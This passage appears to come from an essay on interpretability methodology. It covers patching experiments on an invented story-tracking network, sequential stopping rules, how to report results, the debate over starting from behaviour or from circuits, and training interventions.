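A surviving candidate should also predict mistakes that weren't used to choose it. If the network has room for only one record, then after a story moves the red ball and then the blue one, that record will hold the blue ball's location. Asked about the red ball, the network should usually name the blue ball's box, so it should do worse than guessing when the balls are in different boxes. A network that looks back through the story could search for the red ball and should have no special difficulty with two balls. A similar argument about limited storage led to the prediction that an LSTM would fail on the inner verb of a nested sentence.

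If the prediction fails, the record isn't limited to one ball, but the patches are still evidence that the network uses a record.

### When to stop

To test A against B with an error level of 5%, the experimenter can stop once the odds in favour of A reach 20 to 1. If B is true, the probability that the odds ever get that high is at most 1 in 20, however often the experimenter checks. In this example each patch changes the odds by a factor of 4, so they pass 20 when they reach 64, after three more successes than failures. If A is true, this takes five patches on average. An experimenter who followed this rule would have stopped before the tenth patch, using fewer patches to reject B but leaving less data for testing the mixture.

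Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow this kind of repeated checking. Someone who checks the result after every few patches and stops when it seems favourable will be wrong more often than the stated 5%. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, which stay valid however often the experimenter looks. The number of patches they require depends on how they are built. For one circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a method that adapts to the variation in the data needed 102 patches to establish that the circuit restored, on average, at least 90% of the normal behaviour. A simpler method needed 1,875.

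Experimenters may want to spend more trials on inputs where they expect a candidate explanation to fail, but they then have to reweight the results. If long stories make up 10% of the target population but 40% of the sample, each one should count for a quarter of a trial. In Asiaee's tests, concentrating on past failures took more trials than ordinary sampling. The median rose from 88 to 118 for showing that a poor explanation was poor, and from 1,217 to 3,800 for certifying a good one. The reason to concentrate on likely failures is to find counterexamples and study them.

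Searching for the best place to patch makes lucky results more likely, and this could have affected the backpatching results. Under B, an experimenter who tried 1,000 combinations of layer and word, with new pairs each time, would have a 58% chance of seeing seven or more successes in ten at least once. The usual remedies are to demand stronger evidence or to retest the chosen place on new pairs.

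Stopping also makes sense when the remaining candidates make the same predictions about whatever the experimenter wants to know. Someone who wants to correct the network's answers by editing its record can't stop yet, because A and the mixture predict different success rates for those edits.

### Reporting what remains

After the first ten patches, all of which fit the pattern, and the ten patches into failing runs, an honest report of the invented experiment would be short:

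- Excluded: the look-back as the only procedure, and a faulty record as the cause of the errors.
- Still standing: a running record with a late switch, either alone or mixed with a look-back on up to about 26% of stories.
- Inputs covered: two-box stories like those in the sample, with patches at the final full stop.

The report should also give an interval for the patching result, since seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 35% to 93%. Asiaee's checklist adds the population of inputs, how the experimenter chose the interventions, the exact score, and any correction for testing many components. Asiaee is clear that these details address estimation but not identification, so a precise success rate doesn't show that the candidate describes the network correctly.

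### Whether to start with behaviour or circuits

The procedure starts with a list of candidates, and researchers disagree about where that list should come from. Neuroscientists had this debate earlier. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers should usually analyse behaviour before studying the neurons that produce it. They hold that behavioural work provides understanding and that interventions test causes.

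Barn owls, for example, can locate sounds in the dark. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed that a brain could do this by delaying the signal from one ear until it coincided with the signal from the other. Researchers then knew to look for delay lines and coincidence detectors, and they largely found them in owls. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm, so knowing the task suggested what to look for but didn't establish the mechanism.

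Krakauer and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Jonas and Kording treated a simulated microprocessor as a brain. They disabled transistors and recorded activity while the chip ran three video games, but their methods did not come close to recovering the chip's basic design. The experiment is good evidence that interventions can reveal little without hypotheses, but weaker evidence that behavioural analysis would have succeeded, because the "behaviour" was ten seconds of each game with nobody playing.

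Buzsáki (2020) makes the opposite case in *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, an essay written in 2001. Neuroscientists take words such as "attention" and "emotion" from philosophy and psychology, then search the brain for corresponding mechanisms that may not exist. Buzsáki would start with brain activity and derive the vocabulary from it. Buzsáki's teacher, Endre Grastyán, studied cats and linked a rhythm in the hippocampus to orienting towards something new. Cornelius Vanderwolf, studying rats, linked the same rhythm to voluntary movement. Buzsáki suspects that the vocabulary contributed to the disagreement between Grastyán's account, which was about input, and Vanderwolf's, which was about output.

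In *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, Poeppel and Adolfi (2020) reply that nobody starts from the brain alone. They distinguish asking what mechanism explains an ability from asking what a given mechanism is for. For example, some barn owl neurons receive signals through fibres whose lengths vary systematically. Poeppel and Adolfi doubt that anyone would have measured these lengths so precisely without already wondering how owls locate sounds.

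Sun and Toneva describe a similar division in research on neural networks between top-down work, which lists possible algorithms first, and bottom-up work, which starts from the data. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that the field has overlooked many ways behaviour can guide the search for mechanisms, and that studying behaviour should mean more than scoring a model on a benchmark. Ku and colleagues give an example of richer behavioural evidence. Models that process images sometimes combine features of different objects, much as a person might remember a red square and a blue circle as a red circle. The risk of mixing up features predicts how often this happens, which suggests that the models process several objects at once using shared features.

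Starting with circuits is getting easier. *MechRL* (2026) trained an agent to remove connections from a model until only a circuit remained. The same agent found circuits for twelve behaviours and for new ones, without a separate search for each. But even this approach starts from a behaviour, because researchers usually judge a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's outputs on chosen inputs. The practical disagreement is about how carefully to study the behaviour before looking inside the model.

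Researchers who start with behaviour may leave the right algorithm off their list of candidates. Li and colleagues took three of their four candidate algorithms for tracking permutations from earlier work. They knew of no earlier proposal for the fourth, the parity-associative algorithm, which many of their networks learned. If they had tested only the published candidates, they would have left those networks unexplained or matched them with the wrong algorithm.

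A researcher who starts with circuits may find components that are sufficient on the chosen inputs and mistake them for a single procedure. If the invented network uses the mixture, a circuit that reproduces all its answers will contain both the record and the look-back, but its score will not show that these are two procedures. Behavioural work can uncover such mixtures. Krakauer and colleagues describe experiments in which people adjust their movements to a disturbance. Careful experiments showed that several kinds of learning contribute to their improvement, including deliberate strategies, even though it can look like a single error-correcting process.

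These risks are different enough that it makes sense to alternate between error patterns and interventions. Researchers have reason to extend the list of candidates when they find a component that fits none of them, and to collect errors on untried inputs when they add a new candidate.

### Changing the training

Training interventions provide a third source of evidence. They change which mechanism the network develops, whereas a patch changes one run of a trained network. The experimenter can then check whether the errors and the patching results change together, as they should if the same mechanism produces both.

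Li and colleagues used training as an intervention. Training first on parity switched even pretrained Pythia models from the associative algorithm to the parity-associative one. Networks that first learned to predict the next item in sequences with a simple topic structure always learned the associative algorithm. As a control, other networks trained first on random sequences, and this did not change the proportion that learned each algorithm. The content of the earlier training therefore made the difference, rather than the extra training itself.

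In the invented example, the experimenter could train some copies of the network further on stories that say "the other box", where looking back doesn't work, and train other copies on the same number of ordinary stories. If the original network used the mixture, the first group should learn to look back less often, and patches at the full stop should fail less often on stories that the copies answer correctly. If it used only the record, there would have been no such failures for the extra training to reduce.

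Each group needs several copies, because the order of the training data alone can change which algorithm a network learns. If each copy had an even chance of learning to use only the record, all six copies in a group would do so about once in 64 attempts.

Training changes many parts of a network at once, so the retrained copies give only indirect evidence about how often the original looked back. A copy that has stopped looking back is good evidence that training can remove the look-back. Patching the original is a better way to test how often it looked back.
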